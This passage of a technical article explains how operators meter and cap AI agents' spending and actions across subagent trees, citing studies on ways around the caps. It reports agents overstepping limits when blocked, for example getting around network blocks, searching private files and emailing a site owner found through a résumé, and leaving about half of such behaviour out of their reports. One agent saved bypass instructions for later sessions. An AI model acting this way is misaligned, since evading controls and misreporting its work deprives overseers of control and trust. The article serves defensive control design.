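The paper proves that the damage an agent could do never grows along such a chain. Every resource has a score between 0 and 1 for the damage its misuse could do, and an agent can reach a resource only if the score fits within what remains of its blast-radius ceiling. The proof requires that a subagent can use only resources its parent can use, that its ceiling is no higher than its parent's, and that it starts with everything its parent has already used counted against it.

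Suppose the ceiling is 1, the support agent has already used 0.7, and the customer database has a score of 0.5. The agent has only 0.3 left, so it can't access the database. If a new subagent started from zero, the agent could get around its ceiling by delegating the job. Starting the subagent at 0.7 prevents this.

The theorem covers a single chain, but a tree has many. If two subagents both start at 0.7 and the software counts their use separately, each can add 0.3, bringing the total to 1.3. A single count for the whole session would prevent this, much as the shared ledger does in *FactGate*. A shared count still ends with the session, however, and in one of the paper's tests, an attack that read data in one session and sent it out in another succeeded.

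The software made the expected decision in all 99 delegation chains in the paper's tests, which were two to eight steps long. Its effect on useful work was measured by running Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 combinations of a user's task and a planted attack from AgentDojo. The share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the software refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve such actions. These losses come from six authorization checks working together, including one on whether an action fits the declared task, so they don't isolate the effect of the budget.

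### Limits on depth and number

Even when a tree stays within its refund ceiling, each extra agent makes an unmetered action more likely. Operators therefore also limit the tree's depth and how many subagents can run.

A maximum depth of three is a common default, used by *AIP* and by *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small models. *AESP* allows five levels. But a depth limit does little unless something also limits the number of children. Three levels below the root contain 155 subagents if every agent starts five, and 8,420 if each starts 20. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), which also stops at three levels by default, subagents have the same tools as their parent and can start others. When there are more than five items, the parent writes a script to start the subagents, so a limit on the parent's tool calls wouldn't limit their number.

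Anthropic's Claude Code allows three levels and 20 subagents at a time by default, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The limit of 20 doesn't cap the total, because if each subagent takes five minutes, 20 slots are enough for 240 subagents an hour. A resumed subagent also starts even when all the slots are full, and a mode called ultracode ignores the limit. If a user gives one background subagent a permission that lasts beyond a single call, the permission applies to the whole session, including the main conversation.

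Products differ in whether a subagent's spending counts toward its parent's limit. With Redpanda's budgets, a subagent with its own name would get its own allowance. With Cloudflare's per-label budgets, a subagent would share its parent's allowance if both send the same label. Ye and Tan compared eight agent frameworks, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK, and found that all of them could limit the number of rounds but none had a conservation rule for delegated budgets.

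An operator can also apply the conservation rule to the number of agents. If the support agent may create 30 subagents in total, it can start five and let each start five more, which uses up all 30. Eisenach and colleagues instead use permissions to control which subagents an agent can start. An agent can be allowed to start none, only subagents that end when the call that started them returns, or lasting ones.

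### Charging for the power to act

Counting every subagent equally can discourage useful work. Suppose the support agent needs to start 40 subagents to investigate one claim each, and 15 of the claims are valid. If the software sets aside $50 whenever a subagent starts, the $1,000 ceiling allows only 20 subagents. If it sets aside $50 only when a subagent asks to pay a refund, all 40 can investigate, and the refunds total $750.

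Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, proposes a risk budget shared across a tree of subagents. The budget is a probability, such as a 1% chance that the tree causes a catastrophe. Subagents first work in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can't cause that harm. This work uses none of the risk budget, but it does use computing power, which needs its own ceiling. When a subagent asks for permission to act outside the sandbox, the software deducts an upper estimate of the risk from the budget. Wang proves that if each estimate is valid, the chance of any catastrophe stays within the budget, even if the failures have a common cause.

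The estimate has to account for why the parent chose that subagent. If half the claims carry no risk and half carry a 2% risk, the average is 1%. But if the parent sends only the suspicious claims on for payment, each should count as 2% against the budget, and counting the average instead would let through twice the intended risk.

Wang also models how risk grows when agents with the power to act can start others with the same power. The table applies the model's formulas to a tree with no depth limit. Each agent that can act starts five subagents and independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe.

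| Chance that a subagent gets the power to act | Average number of children with that power | Chance of at least one catastrophe in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 20% | 1 | About 5% |
| 30% | 1.5 | At least 68% |

If agents spawn more than one subagent each on average, the tree may never stop growing, and making each agent safer no longer brings the total risk close to zero. A depth limit removes that problem, but the risk can still be high: with three levels below the root and all 156 agents able to act, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 14%. A conserved risk budget holds the total at the chosen level however the tree grows, provided the risk estimates are right. Wang's results come from mathematics and simulations, so they don't show how accurately an operator could estimate the risk of a real action.

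## Charging an action: checking, reserving and settling

A ceiling works only if the gateway has a record of what the agents have already used when it checks the next action. The gateway can measure a model call's total usage only when the response is complete, which is how one agent that Ye and Tan tested could use 56,000 tokens when its share was 40,000.

Suppose the company allows $20 a day for model calls, and one call costs at most 50 cents. A gateway that adds up costs after each response lets a call through whenever the total is below $20. At $19.90 it allows one more call, and spending can reach $20.40. If 20 sessions each send a call when the total is $19.90, it allows all 20, and spending can reach $29.90. The overrun can be almost the maximum cost of a call times the number of calls in progress.

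### Overruns in public bug reports

Sajjad Khan collected reports of real overruns from GitHub for *Token Budgets*. Khan selected 21 agent-building projects that had at least 1,000 stars and either offered a budget setting or had a bug report about runaway costs. Khan then searched their reports for words such as "budget" and "infinite loop" and kept 110 of the 167 results. In 63 of the 110, a user described an actual overrun. Most of the others were requests for a budget feature or admissions by developers that one was missing.

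The 63 cases show that independent teams keep making the same mistakes, but not how often agents overrun their budgets. Khan chose projects and reports because they mentioned the problem, and nobody counted the runs in which nothing went wrong. The count of 63 also depends on how one separates bugs from feature requests. As a check, Khan examined 20 popular agent projects without first searching for budget problems and found similar reports in 12 of them, though only one person classified those reports.

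Khan also gave agents a task that kept failing and being retried, under a two-cent ceiling. Five existing tools exceeded the ceiling in all 30 of their runs. Three limited steps instead of dollars, and two added up the cost after each call. Khan's own library, which checks before each call, never exceeded the ceiling. Khan set the model to answer almost identically each time, so 30 runs are only slightly better evidence than one.

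### Reserve, dispatch, settle, release

A gateway can avoid charging the budget too late by counting an action's maximum cost before the action runs and correcting the amount afterwards. Suppose the agent has paid $900 today and a customer returns a lamp priced at $50. The refund may be less than $50, because the payment system will deduct any voucher the customer used.

1. **Reserve.** The gateway checks that the $900, any other reservations and the new $50 add up to at most $1,000. It then records a $50 reservation, which leaves $50 available.
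2. **Dispatch.** The gateway sends the refund to the payment system with a unique identifier.
3. **Settle.** The payment system reports that it paid $42, because the customer had used an $8 voucher. The gateway replaces the reservation with a charge of $42.
4. **Release.** The other $8 becomes available again, so the agent has $58 left. (Programmers usually call this step a refund, which would be confusing here.)

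The comparison *S* + *w*(*a*) ≤ *C* still applies, but *S* now includes reservations and *w*(*a*) is the largest possible charge for the action. For a model call, the gateway calculates that maximum from the length of the request and a limit on the length of the response.

### Two subagents and the last $50

Reservations prevent an overrun only if no other request can come between the check and the reservation. Suppose the agent has paid $950 and two subagents each ask to refund $50 at almost the same moment. A carelessly written gateway might handle them like this:

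| Step | Request A | Request B | Recorded total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads $950, so $50 remains | | $950 |
| 2 | | Reads $950, so $50 remains | $950 |
| 3 | Pays $50 and records $1,000 | | $1,000 |
| 4 | | Pays $50 and records $1,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose an agent has a $1,000 budget and has spent $950. If it requests two $50 payments at once, the gateway may read $950 for both, approve both, and record a total of $1,000 each time. The company has then paid $1,050, but the overspending doesn't show in the total. This is called a race. The gateway can prevent it by checking the budget and reserving the money in one uninterruptible step. It can use a lock, which makes other requests wait while one reads and changes the total, or a single database command that adds $50 only if the total is at most $950. The gateway needs to hold the lock only until it has recorded the reservation, so slow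 payments can still run in parallel.

Khan traced 11 of the 110 reports to subagents running in parallel, though two people who sorted the reports by cause agreed only moderately. To reproduce the race, Khan had three subagents each make one model call against a shared ceiling. Each call cost 23 thousandths of a cent, and the versions that reserved budget set aside 31 thousandths per call.

| Design | Ceiling | Calls allowed | Spent | Runs over the ceiling |
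|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Typed budget, split three ways | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Typed budget, split three ways | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

Khan designed the typed budget, which uses a feature of the programming language Rust that lets a value have only one owner at a time. When a parent hands part of its budget to a subagent, the parent's code can no longer use that part. A programmer who tries to share or copy a budget gets an error before the program can run.

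Khan's test shows how the race works but not how often it happens. Without a lock, the subagents overspend only if their calls together exceed the ceiling. The typed budget's first result is less impressive than it looks because no call ran; each subagent's share of 20 was too small for a reservation of 31. Khan acknowledges that a correct lock controls spending just as well. The typed budget's advantage is that nobody can forget the lock, but it works only inside a single Rust program, and none of the 21 projects is written in Rust.

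### The price of caution

Khan's simplest method estimates the cost of a request from its size and, for Anthropic's models, doubles the result. It reserves about four to six times what calls cost. The gateway releases most of the excess when the call settles, so the day's total changes little, but fewer calls can run at once. Suppose a model call costs 10 cents and the gateway reserves 50. Once the agent has spent $15 of its $20 budget, the remaining $5 covers ten reservations. If all 20 sessions make a call at once, ten have to wait, although the 20 calls together would cost only $2.

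Reserving more than a call costs also leaves some of the budget unspent. Khan ran 40 tasks under a five-cent limit, and the library allowed 22 and refused 18 after spending 4.04 cents. Reservations averaged 5.64 times the actual cost, or about one cent, so the remaining 0.96 cents couldn't cover another reservation. An estimate that adjusts to past calls reduced the typical reservation to about twice the cost. Counting tokens exactly with the provider's software brought reservations close to the true cost, but added one to two seconds to each call.

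Cautious reservations need to be larger for reasoning models, which, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, use extra tokens to work through a problem before they answer. Khan excludes these models from the library's guarantee, arguing that providers bill for hidden reasoning that the response limit doesn't cover. But Anthropic's *adaptive thinking* describes its response limit as a hard cap on reasoning and answer together, and a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Limiting maximum number of reasoning tokens*, gives the same rule for OpenAI's models.

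The gateway can therefore reserve enough for the whole limit, but the call may need far less. At $15 per million tokens, a limit of 16,000 tokens reserves 24 cents for a call that may use 1,000 tokens and cost 1.5 cents. A lower limit reserves less, but a model that reaches it while still reasoning returns no answer, and the company still pays for the reasoning. The gateway also shouldn't base the reservation on Anthropic's separate reasoning budget, which *Extended thinking* describes as a target that the model can miss.

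Old estimates can also become wrong even if the company's software doesn't change. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* warns that when customers move from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to a newer model, an unchanged request can start to produce reasoning, which AWS bills.

Settlement depends on the provider reporting usage correctly. Khan simulated 1,000 sessions with a provider that reported half the true cost, and 666 of them exceeded the ceiling. When the provider reported a fifth of the cost, every session exceeded the ceiling, by an average of 138%. Comparing the records with the real bill after every third call cut that average overrun to 23%. When someone cancels a response partway through, the usage report may never arrive, so the gateway should keep the full reservation until it can check the bill.

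### When the reply never comes

Suppose the gateway sends a request for a $50 refund and receives no reply for 30 seconds. Either the request never arrived, or the payment system paid the customer and its reply was lost. The gateway can't distinguish the two cases, even by waiting longer.

Zhu and Wang give an example of the late spending that the conservation rule for trees can't prevent. A coordinator with a budget of two payments allots one to each of two workers, A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost, so the coordinator treats A as failed, takes back the payment recorded as unused and reallots it to B, which makes a second payment. A's original payment then goes through late, for a total of three, although the workers' shares never added up to more than two.

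Their solution is to keep an uncertain action charged at its maximum. Every unit of the budget is always in exactly one of six states, and the six amounts add up to what the operator issued:

available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + forfeited = issued

| State | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Available | An agent may use it | $300 |
| In transit | On its way from one agent to another, and neither may use it | $100 |
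| Reserved | Set aside for an action that the gateway has not yet sent | $50 |
| Uncertain | The gateway may have sent the action, and the outcome is unknown | $50 |
| Spent | The payment system has confirmed it | $450 |
| Forfeited | The operator has given up on finding out, and it never comes back | $50 |
| Issued | | $1,000 |

The equation only keeps the books internally consistent. Zhu and Wang add a second condition that ties them to real payments. Each payment must match exactly one reservation, and that reservation must be large enough to cover it.

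Uncertain money becomes spent or available again only when there is evidence about the payment. If the payment system confirms a $42 refund, $42 counts as spent and $8 becomes available again. The whole $50 returns only if the payment system certifies that it never accepted the request and never will. To certify this, it must first start rejecting requests from the lost worker, then check that it had not already accepted the request, because an accepted request may still go through.

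The order in which the gateway updates its records and sends payments also matters if it crashes. Zhu and Wang's gateway marks the $50 as uncertain before it sends the payment. If it crashes between the two steps, the $50 stays unavailable even though nobody was paid. If it sent the payment first, a crash could leave a payment that no record covers.

Their budget is a single grant that never refills. The refund company uses a 24-hour total, so it also has to decide when an uncertain refund leaves that total. Suppose the agent sends $1,000 in refunds at 9:00 on Monday, but the payment system doesn't pay them until 11:00. If the gateway counts the 24 hours from when it sent them, it can pay another $1,000 at 9:01 on Tuesday, making $2,000 in just over 22 hours. The company can avoid this by counting each refund from when the gateway sends it until 24 hours after it settles.

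This caution makes the budget vulnerable to outages. If the payment system stops responding, 20 refunds of $50 use up the whole ceiling, even if none of them went through. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that a compromised agent could cause this on purpose, and recommend capping how much each subagent can reserve.

### Disconnected branches and shared descendants

Suppose the company runs subagents in two data centres, east and west, and the connection between them fails when $50 is left. Zhu and Wang prove that the two sites can't both remain able to spend it safely:

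1. If only the east site gets a refund request, it has to approve it, because the money is there and it can't ask the west site.
2. If only the west site gets a request, it has to approve it for the same reason.
3. If both get a request, each site knows exactly what it knew in the earlier cases, so both approve and the company pays $100.

The company has to give up either the ceiling or the guarantee that both sites can always pay. It can divide the budget beforehand, for example $500 for each site, so that each can spend its share during an outage. As with subagents' shares, one site can run out while the other has money left, and moving that money has to wait until the connection is restored.

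Combining work from several agents can cause a similar mistake. Suppose two subagents investigate a batch of claims under a shared $200 allowance, and a third agent reviews their results. If the software gives the reviewer the sum of the two subagents' reported balances, the reviewer gets $400, because both reported the same $200. In Zhu and Wang's design, reading another agent's results doesn't transfer its budget. The software lets an agent combine budgets from several parents only after confirming that they contain different units, and it removes those units from the parents in the same step. When the researchers deliberately left out that check and accepted outdated records, their model counted four units as eight.

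### Where the meter has to sit

The meter has to be outside the model, where the agent can't ignore or change it. A budget library inside the agent's program is better than an instruction to the model, but other code in the same program may bypass it. Khan considers limits on the provider's servers stronger for this reason, though they can't cover several providers or divide a session's budget among its agents.

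Every path to the tool must also go through the meter. If the support agent has the password for the payment system, it can pay refunds without going through the gateway. The company should give the password only to the gateway and block other connections to the payment system. Even then, actions that no meter covers, such as fee waivers, remain outside the budget.

The gateway should refuse refunds when it can't read or update the total. Otherwise, anyone who could crash the counter would have an unlimited budget. Until the counter is back, every customer who wants a refund has to go to an employee. To keep some refunds available, the company could set aside $100 for each gateway in advance, the same method that lets a disconnected data centre keep working. Zhu and Wang's gateway also refuses requests that contain fields it doesn't recognise, if those fields could change what the action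 does.

### What the proofs assume

Zhu and Wang prove that the payments can't exceed the budget, but only under nine assumptions. These matter most for the refund company:

| Assumption | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| No action can cost more than its reservation | One action exceeds the ceiling |
| The gateway's database makes each change completely or not at all, and keeps it after a crash | The same $50 is available twice, or disappears |
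| The gateway correctly identifies what each request does | A refund that looks like an email uses none of the refund ceiling |
| The payment system recognises repeated requests and reports outcomes truthfully | Customers get paid twice, or the gateway releases money that has already gone out |
| Agents have no other route to the payment system | Refunds go out that never enter the total |

The company can control the database and the passwords, but it depends on its payment provider to report truthfully and to provide a way to check on a lost request. If the provider only sends receipts and one goes missing, the company may never find out whether the $50 was spent. Khan's guarantee needs similar assumptions, including that the provider's prices stay the same during a session. The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of the library, and Khan leaves open whether the compiled program always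 behaves the same way.

Zhu and Wang had software check all 16,592 states of a small model of their design, with two units and two agents, and found no violation. They also ran a prototype through ten scenarios, killing its processes nine times at awkward moments, and again found no violation. As they had predicted, the design failed when they changed it to release money after a timeout. The prototype used a simulated payment system and didn't include agents with several parents or transfers between databases.

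The proofs also treat each grant separately. If two managers each authorize $1,000 in refunds for the same day, the agents can pay out $2,000 in total, and both ledgers will balance.

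## How large the budget should be and what happens when it runs out

Accurate accounting keeps the refund agent within $1,000 a day, but $1,000 may not be the right amount. A ceiling that is too high lets a fault do expensive damage, and one that is too low causes false stops, in which valid refunds have to wait for an employee. The company can base the ceiling on the loss it can bear or on what the agent normally needs.

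### The loss the company can bear

The company can set a ceiling by dividing the largest loss it could absorb by the number of windows a fault could last, here 30 daily windows because bad refunds take 30 days to find. A maximum loss of $30,000 gives a ceiling of $1,000 a day, and one of $9,000 gives $300, or six refunds. This method needs no records of past use, and the limit holds even if the agent fails in a new way, but it ignores how many customers are owed money.

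### What the agent normally needs

The company sets a ceiling from normal use by picking a percentile of past demand. Suppose that valid refunds totaled $600 a day on 50 of 100 days, $800 on 30, $1,000 on 15, $1,400 on four, and $5,000 on one day during a product recall. The 95th percentile is $1,000, because demand was at or below that amount on 95 days. The table shows how different ceilings would have affected the 1,592 valid refunds of $50 in that period.

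| Daily ceiling | Days the agent runs out | Valid refunds passed to employees | Most lost in 30 days if every refund is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 100 | 992 | $9,000 |
| $600 | 50 | 392 | $18,000 |
| $800 | 20 | 192 | $24,000 |
| $1,000 | 5 | 112 | $30,000 |
| $1,400 | 1 | 72 | $42,000 |
| $5,000 | 0 | 0 | $150,000 |

Suppose each refund passed to an employee costs the company $5 in wages and customer annoyance. Raising the ceiling from $800 to $1,000 avoids passing on 80 refunds, which saves $400, but adds $6,000 to the worst loss. That is worthwhile if the chance of such a fault in those 100 days is below 400 ÷ 6,000, or 6.7%. Raising it again to $1,400 saves another $200 but adds another $12,000 to the worst loss, which is worthwhile only if the chance is below 1.7%. A company that puts the chance at 3% should stop at $1,000.

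If the company can bear a loss of only $9,000, no ceiling suits both the company and its customers unless the company finds bad refunds sooner. If it can bear far more than normal use requires, a ceiling based on normal use is still better, because it stops a fault sooner and causes few false stops.

Past use can also mislead. Once the $1,000 ceiling applies, the agent never pays more than $1,000 a day, so a percentile calculated from its payments can't exceed that even if demand doubles. The company should therefore include the refunds that employees paid in the calculation. Bad refunds also push the percentile up, and a fraudster could raise it by claiming slightly more each week. The budget should therefore not exceed the loss the company can bear, even if the percentile is higher.

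### False stops in tests of agents

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple tasks on simulated computers and introduced a fault, such as a missing file. Many agents responded unsafely, for example by searching private files or getting around a block. The researchers then calculated how a step limit would have affected the recorded runs.

| Step limit | Unsafe behaviour prevented | Successful error-free runs cut off |
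|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69.8% | 49.8% |
| 5 | 50.1% | 35.5% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 10.6% |
| 20 | 5.3% | 4.4% |

These figures look worse given how rare unsafe runs are. If one run in 100 is unsafe, a ten-step limit applied to 10,000 runs would stop 20 of the 100 unsafe runs and cut off about 1,050 normal ones. A single limit for every task works badly because some tasks need many steps even when nothing goes wrong. Jha and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for each task.

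Some runs that a limit cuts off would have failed anyway. In the web search tests of *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash hit a limit of 30 searches on 43% of the questions and a limit of 100 on only 3%. Raising the limit from 30 to 100 increased the share of correct answers only from 9.0% to 10.0%, so the agents could not answer most of the questions that needed more searches. A higher limit helped much more on programming tasks, where an agent solved 36.8% with a limit of 50 tool calls, 53.2% with 60 and 63.0% with 70. An operator who sets a limit from past runs should therefore look at how much the successful ones used.

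### Thresholds from past runs

RATION, a system by Du and colleagues, applies this idea to each type of task. Before a task starts, a language model assigns the user's request to a category and extracts any limits the user stated, such as a named recipient or a maximum of three emails. Ordinary software then checks every tool call and blocks any that breaks a stated limit or uses a tool that past runs in that category never used.

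RATION also sets thresholds for total calls, write calls and tokens, each at the 95th percentile of past harmless runs in the category. If new runs resemble the old ones, each threshold interrupts about 5% of harmless runs, and the three together interrupt between 5% and 15%. With fewer than 20 past runs, each threshold is the highest value among them.

An agent can exceed these thresholds if it insists. When a call would exceed one, the software holds the call, asks the agent to reread the user's request, and multiplies the threshold by 1.5. An agent that starts with a threshold of 20 calls and insists every time can make 200 calls after six interruptions.

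Du and colleagues tested RATION against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads. They added RATION's controls one at a time on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, and on the telecom tasks of a larger benchmark, DTap. Completed tasks in the table are those the agent finished while under attack.

| Control added | Cumulative? | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed | Telecom: attacks that succeeded | Telecom: tasks completed |
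|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.7% | 55.1% | 42.3% | 80.6% |
| User's limits on single actions | No | 22.4% | 59.4% | 17.2% | 79.3% |
| User's limits on totals | Yes | 9.1% | 63.0% | 14.7% | 78.5% |
| List of tools used in past runs | No | 5.9% | 63.6% | 6.4% | 77.0% |
| Thresholds from past runs | Yes | 1.4% | 57.3% | 6.4% | 79.2% |

On AgentDyn, the two cumulative controls account for about a third of the total reduction in successful attacks, compared with 7% on the telecom tasks, where the thresholds from past runs stopped no further attacks. These shares depend on the order of the controls, because each control is credited only with stopping attacks that the earlier ones let through.

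The thresholds had a mixed effect on task completion. On AgentDyn, they lowered the share of tasks completed under attack by 6.3 percentage points, and the share completed without an attack fell from 70.0% to 63.3%. The margin of error on the 63.3% figure is about 12 points, so that drop may be due to chance. On the telecom tasks, both shares rose by two to three points. Across all of DTap, agents with all controls on completed 80.4% of attack-free tasks, compared with 80.7% for undefended agents, while the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 38.7% to 16.5%.

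The AgentDyn results come from GPT-4.1, an older model that Du and colleagues chose because GPT-5.4 resisted every AgentDyn attack even without a defence. Attackers who could revise their attacks after seeing the results succeeded against RATION on up to 15.7% of the telecom tasks. Every successful attack altered the descriptions of the agent's tools, which RATION assumes are trustworthy.

The choice of percentile barely changed the attack success rate on AgentDyn, which was 1.1% with thresholds at the 80th percentile, 1.4% at the 95th and 1.0% at the maximum. A possible reason is that an interruption does little harm, since an agent with a good reason can propose the same call again. At the refund company, however, a customer waits when the ceiling is reached, and setting it at the 80th percentile instead of the 95th delays 80 more refunds in 100 days.

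The quality of the records mattered more. When Du and colleagues replaced real past requests with ones a language model had invented, attack success hardly changed. But on one benchmark, the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 80.0% to 48.3%.

### A coding experiment with a token budget

Ye and Tan tested how a budget affects the quality of work. One agent wrote a program, and a second ran it against test cases and either approved it or asked for changes. The pair attempted 70 programming problems twice, once with a budget of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds, and once with no token limit and up to six rounds. In the budgeted version, the software told them how much remained.

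| | With a budget | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per problem | 3,461 | 34,606 |
| Average rounds | 1.71 | 3.00 |
| Average model calls | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Problems solved | 37 of 70 (52.9%) | 42 of 70 (60.0%) |

The budget version used 90% fewer tokens and solved five fewer problems, but the sample is too small to show whether the budget caused that drop. With the reported *p*-value of 0.13, the results are compatible with anything from a gain of about two percentage points to a loss of about 16. Ye and Tan correctly describe the difference as not statistically significant, but that doesn't show the budget was harmless.

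The token ceiling probably did little. The average run used only 7% of it, so the saving must come mainly from the lower limit on rounds, the messages about the budget, or both. Agents with a budget made fewer calls and used about 770 tokens per call, compared with 3,850 without one. The experiment doesn't separate these causes. The budget version was still almost nine times cheaper per solved problem, and an operator could spend some of the savings on a second attempt at the failures.

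### Six responses to an exhausted budget

Suppose a faulty instruction makes the support agent refund $50 on every ticket. Its refunds reach $1,000 after 20 of the day's 200 tickets. The company's losses after that depend on how the gateway responds.

| Response | What happens to the next refund | Most the agent can still pay that day | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert only | It goes out, and an employee gets a message | $9,000 | The loss grows until somebody reads the message |
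| Slow down | The gateway releases one refund an hour | $1,200 | Customers wait, and the loss still grows |
| Ask the agent to reconsider | It goes out if the agent insists | $9,000 | An agent with a faulty instruction will insist |
| Ask a person | It waits for an employee | Whatever employees approve | Up to 180 requests in the queue |
| Read-only mode | The gateway refuses it, but the agent can look up orders and write notes | $0 | An employee has to finish the job |
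| Hard stop | The agent stops working | $0 | Customers with simple questions get no answer either |

Asking the agent to reconsider can work against prompt injection, because the user's request is still sound and the agent can check its actions against that request. In the refund example, the company's own instruction is wrong, so an agent that rereads it will issue the same refund.

AWS recommends cutting off individual runaway sessions and slowing agents down as they approach a daily budget, so that a busy day doesn't end in a shutdown. It also recommends separate limits for each cycle of the agent's loop, each task and each day, all checked before a call instead of reported afterwards. Slowing down alone isn't enough, because a stuck agent like the accounting agent would keep spending at the lower rate.

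An operator can set a mild response to begin at the level of normal use and a strict one at the largest loss it can bear. If the refund company could absorb $42,000 in 30 days, it could slow the agent down at $1,000 a day and stop automatic refunds at $1,400. On the four days when customers were owed $1,400, they would all get their money without an employee's involvement, though some would wait a few hours.

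### Should hard caps be the default?

Willison (2026) argues in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* that every service that charges by usage should cut customers off at a set monthly amount unless they choose otherwise. Agents make it easy to start programs that cost money, and the people starting them have often never run such a service. A warning email doesn't help someone who is asleep while the program spends thousands of dollars. He would let customers remove the cap by ticking a clearly worded box that makes them responsible for the charges.

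Cloud providers have begun to offer such caps. In July 2026 Google Cloud introduced monthly caps on particular services within a project. In September AWS announced a monthly spending limit that pauses a project for the rest of the month when the project reaches it, though Willison notes that AWS was at first releasing it to only some customers. Neither is the kind of default he wants, because the customer has to set the limit.

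The main objection to a hard limit is that a business doesn't want its application to fail because of a budget. Willison replies that most businesses and individuals would prefer errors to an unexpected bill of $10,000 or more. His reply is convincing for a hobby project, where an outage costs almost nothing. But a shop that earns $500 a day and reaches its limit on the 10th of a 30-day month would lose $10,000 in sales if it stayed offline until the next month. The loss would be much smaller if the owner noticed within hours and could raise the limit.

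A default cap still makes sense because operators who don't think about budgets are the least likely to set one. Operators who know that an outage would be expensive can raise the cap, or remove it and rely on night staff. They should keep critical services out of the projects where agents experiment, so that a runaway experiment can't take those services offline.

### Work that stops halfway

A hard stop can also leave a task half done, like the lamp order that the agent cancelled but couldn't refund. If a maintenance agent runs out of actions just after shutting a server down for an update, the server stays off until somebody notices. The gateway can prevent this by checking beforehand that the budget covers every step.

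When the gateway can't predict how many steps a task will take, the order of the steps can make an interruption harmless. An agent that moves customer records from one database to another should copy each record before deleting the original. If the budget runs out between the two steps, the record is duplicated rather than lost.

The actions still available after the budget runs out should include repairs, so that the maintenance agent can restart a server it has shut down. The operator can set a small separate limit on these actions to prevent an endless loop of failed restarts.

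### How agents react when something blocks them

A refusal by the gateway may look to an agent like any other error, and agents often react badly to errors. Jha and colleagues tested agents running models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic on ordinary requests, such as summarising a file. In 64.9% of 2,000 runs with a simulated error, the agent showed at least one behaviour that they rated as medium or high severity. The agents left about half of these behaviours out of their final reports. In 406 successful runs without an error, the researchers used the same method and found only one behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity.

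The case closest to an exhausted budget is a website that refuses requests because it has received too many. In this case, 91.7% of 180 runs included unsafe behaviour. In one run, an agent had to analyse a data file. After repeated refusals, it tried an archive, a search engine and an outside service that fetched pages on its behalf. It found the site owner's résumé, took the email address from it and sent a message asking for the file. The email tool was simulated, so the message never reached the owner.

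The 91.7% probably overstates how often agents would try to evade a company's own budget. The scoring counts repeated retries as an attempt to get around the limit, and some of those retries were probably persistence. The agents were also dealing with a third-party website that kept them from completing the user's request, and nobody had told them that the limit was meant to restrain them.

Du and colleagues tested RATION on two of these scenarios with GPT-5.4. When a web page was missing, the undefended agent did something unsafe in 10 of 12 runs, and the agent with RATION never did. When a website refused requests, the undefended agent acted unsafely in 2 of 18 runs, and the agent with RATION again never did. The rates for refused requests are much lower than those Jha and colleagues found, partly because Du and colleagues counted only unsafe actions that succeeded. With so few runs, the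 missing-page result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 22% with RATION. The agent with RATION also completed every task in the error-free versions of the tests.

Pressure to persist can make an agent behave less safely. In Claude Code's goal mode, the agent keeps working until it reaches a goal set by the user. In a small test with Claude Opus 4.8, Jha and colleagues found 52 unsafe behaviours in 40 runs with goal mode and 39 in 40 runs without it. In one run, the agent recognised a network block and stopped. When goal mode prompted it to continue, it got around the block and saved instructions for doing so in its notes for later sessions.

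An operator should therefore make sure that nothing automatically restarts an agent after its budget runs out and that the agent has no unmetered way to get the same result. The refusal could also say that the limit is deliberate and tell the agent to hand over to an employee. This seems likely to help, but neither team compared different wordings.

### Agents that know how much is left

Agents can also plan better if they know how much of their budget remains. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* added a short message after each tool response stating how many calls the agent had used and how many remained. Under a limit of 50 calls, this raised the share of programming tasks solved from 36.8% to 55.4%, while the agent made almost the same number of calls. On customer service tasks with a limit of ten calls, success rose from 47.8% to 55.5%, and the agent made fewer calls.

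The count of remaining calls may not fully explain the improvement. The message also urged the agent to make the best use of its resources, and an introduction recommended how to act at different budget levels. In the customer service test, raising the limit from 30 calls to 50 made no difference for agents without the message, so the limit was no longer constraining them. Agents with the message still did better at 50 calls (63.2% against 59.0%), so the advice may have helped there more than the count did.

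A tight limit can also lead to hurried work. In another experiment by Ye and Tan, a model solved 70% of 50 logic puzzles with no extended reasoning and a 30-second limit. With medium reasoning and a 90-second limit, it solved 86%. It ran out of time on 26% of the puzzles under the short limit and 10% under the long one. Because both settings changed at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference in accuracy came from the time limit.

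Showing the refund agent how much money is left has a further risk, because it could affect what customers get, whereas the number of calls left mainly affects how the agent works. An agent that sees $40 remaining might offer $40 to someone who is owed $50, or turn down a weak but valid claim to save money for later. The company can avoid this by showing the agent its remaining calls but not its remaining dollars, and having the gateway pass any refund that exceeds the remaining budget to an employee.
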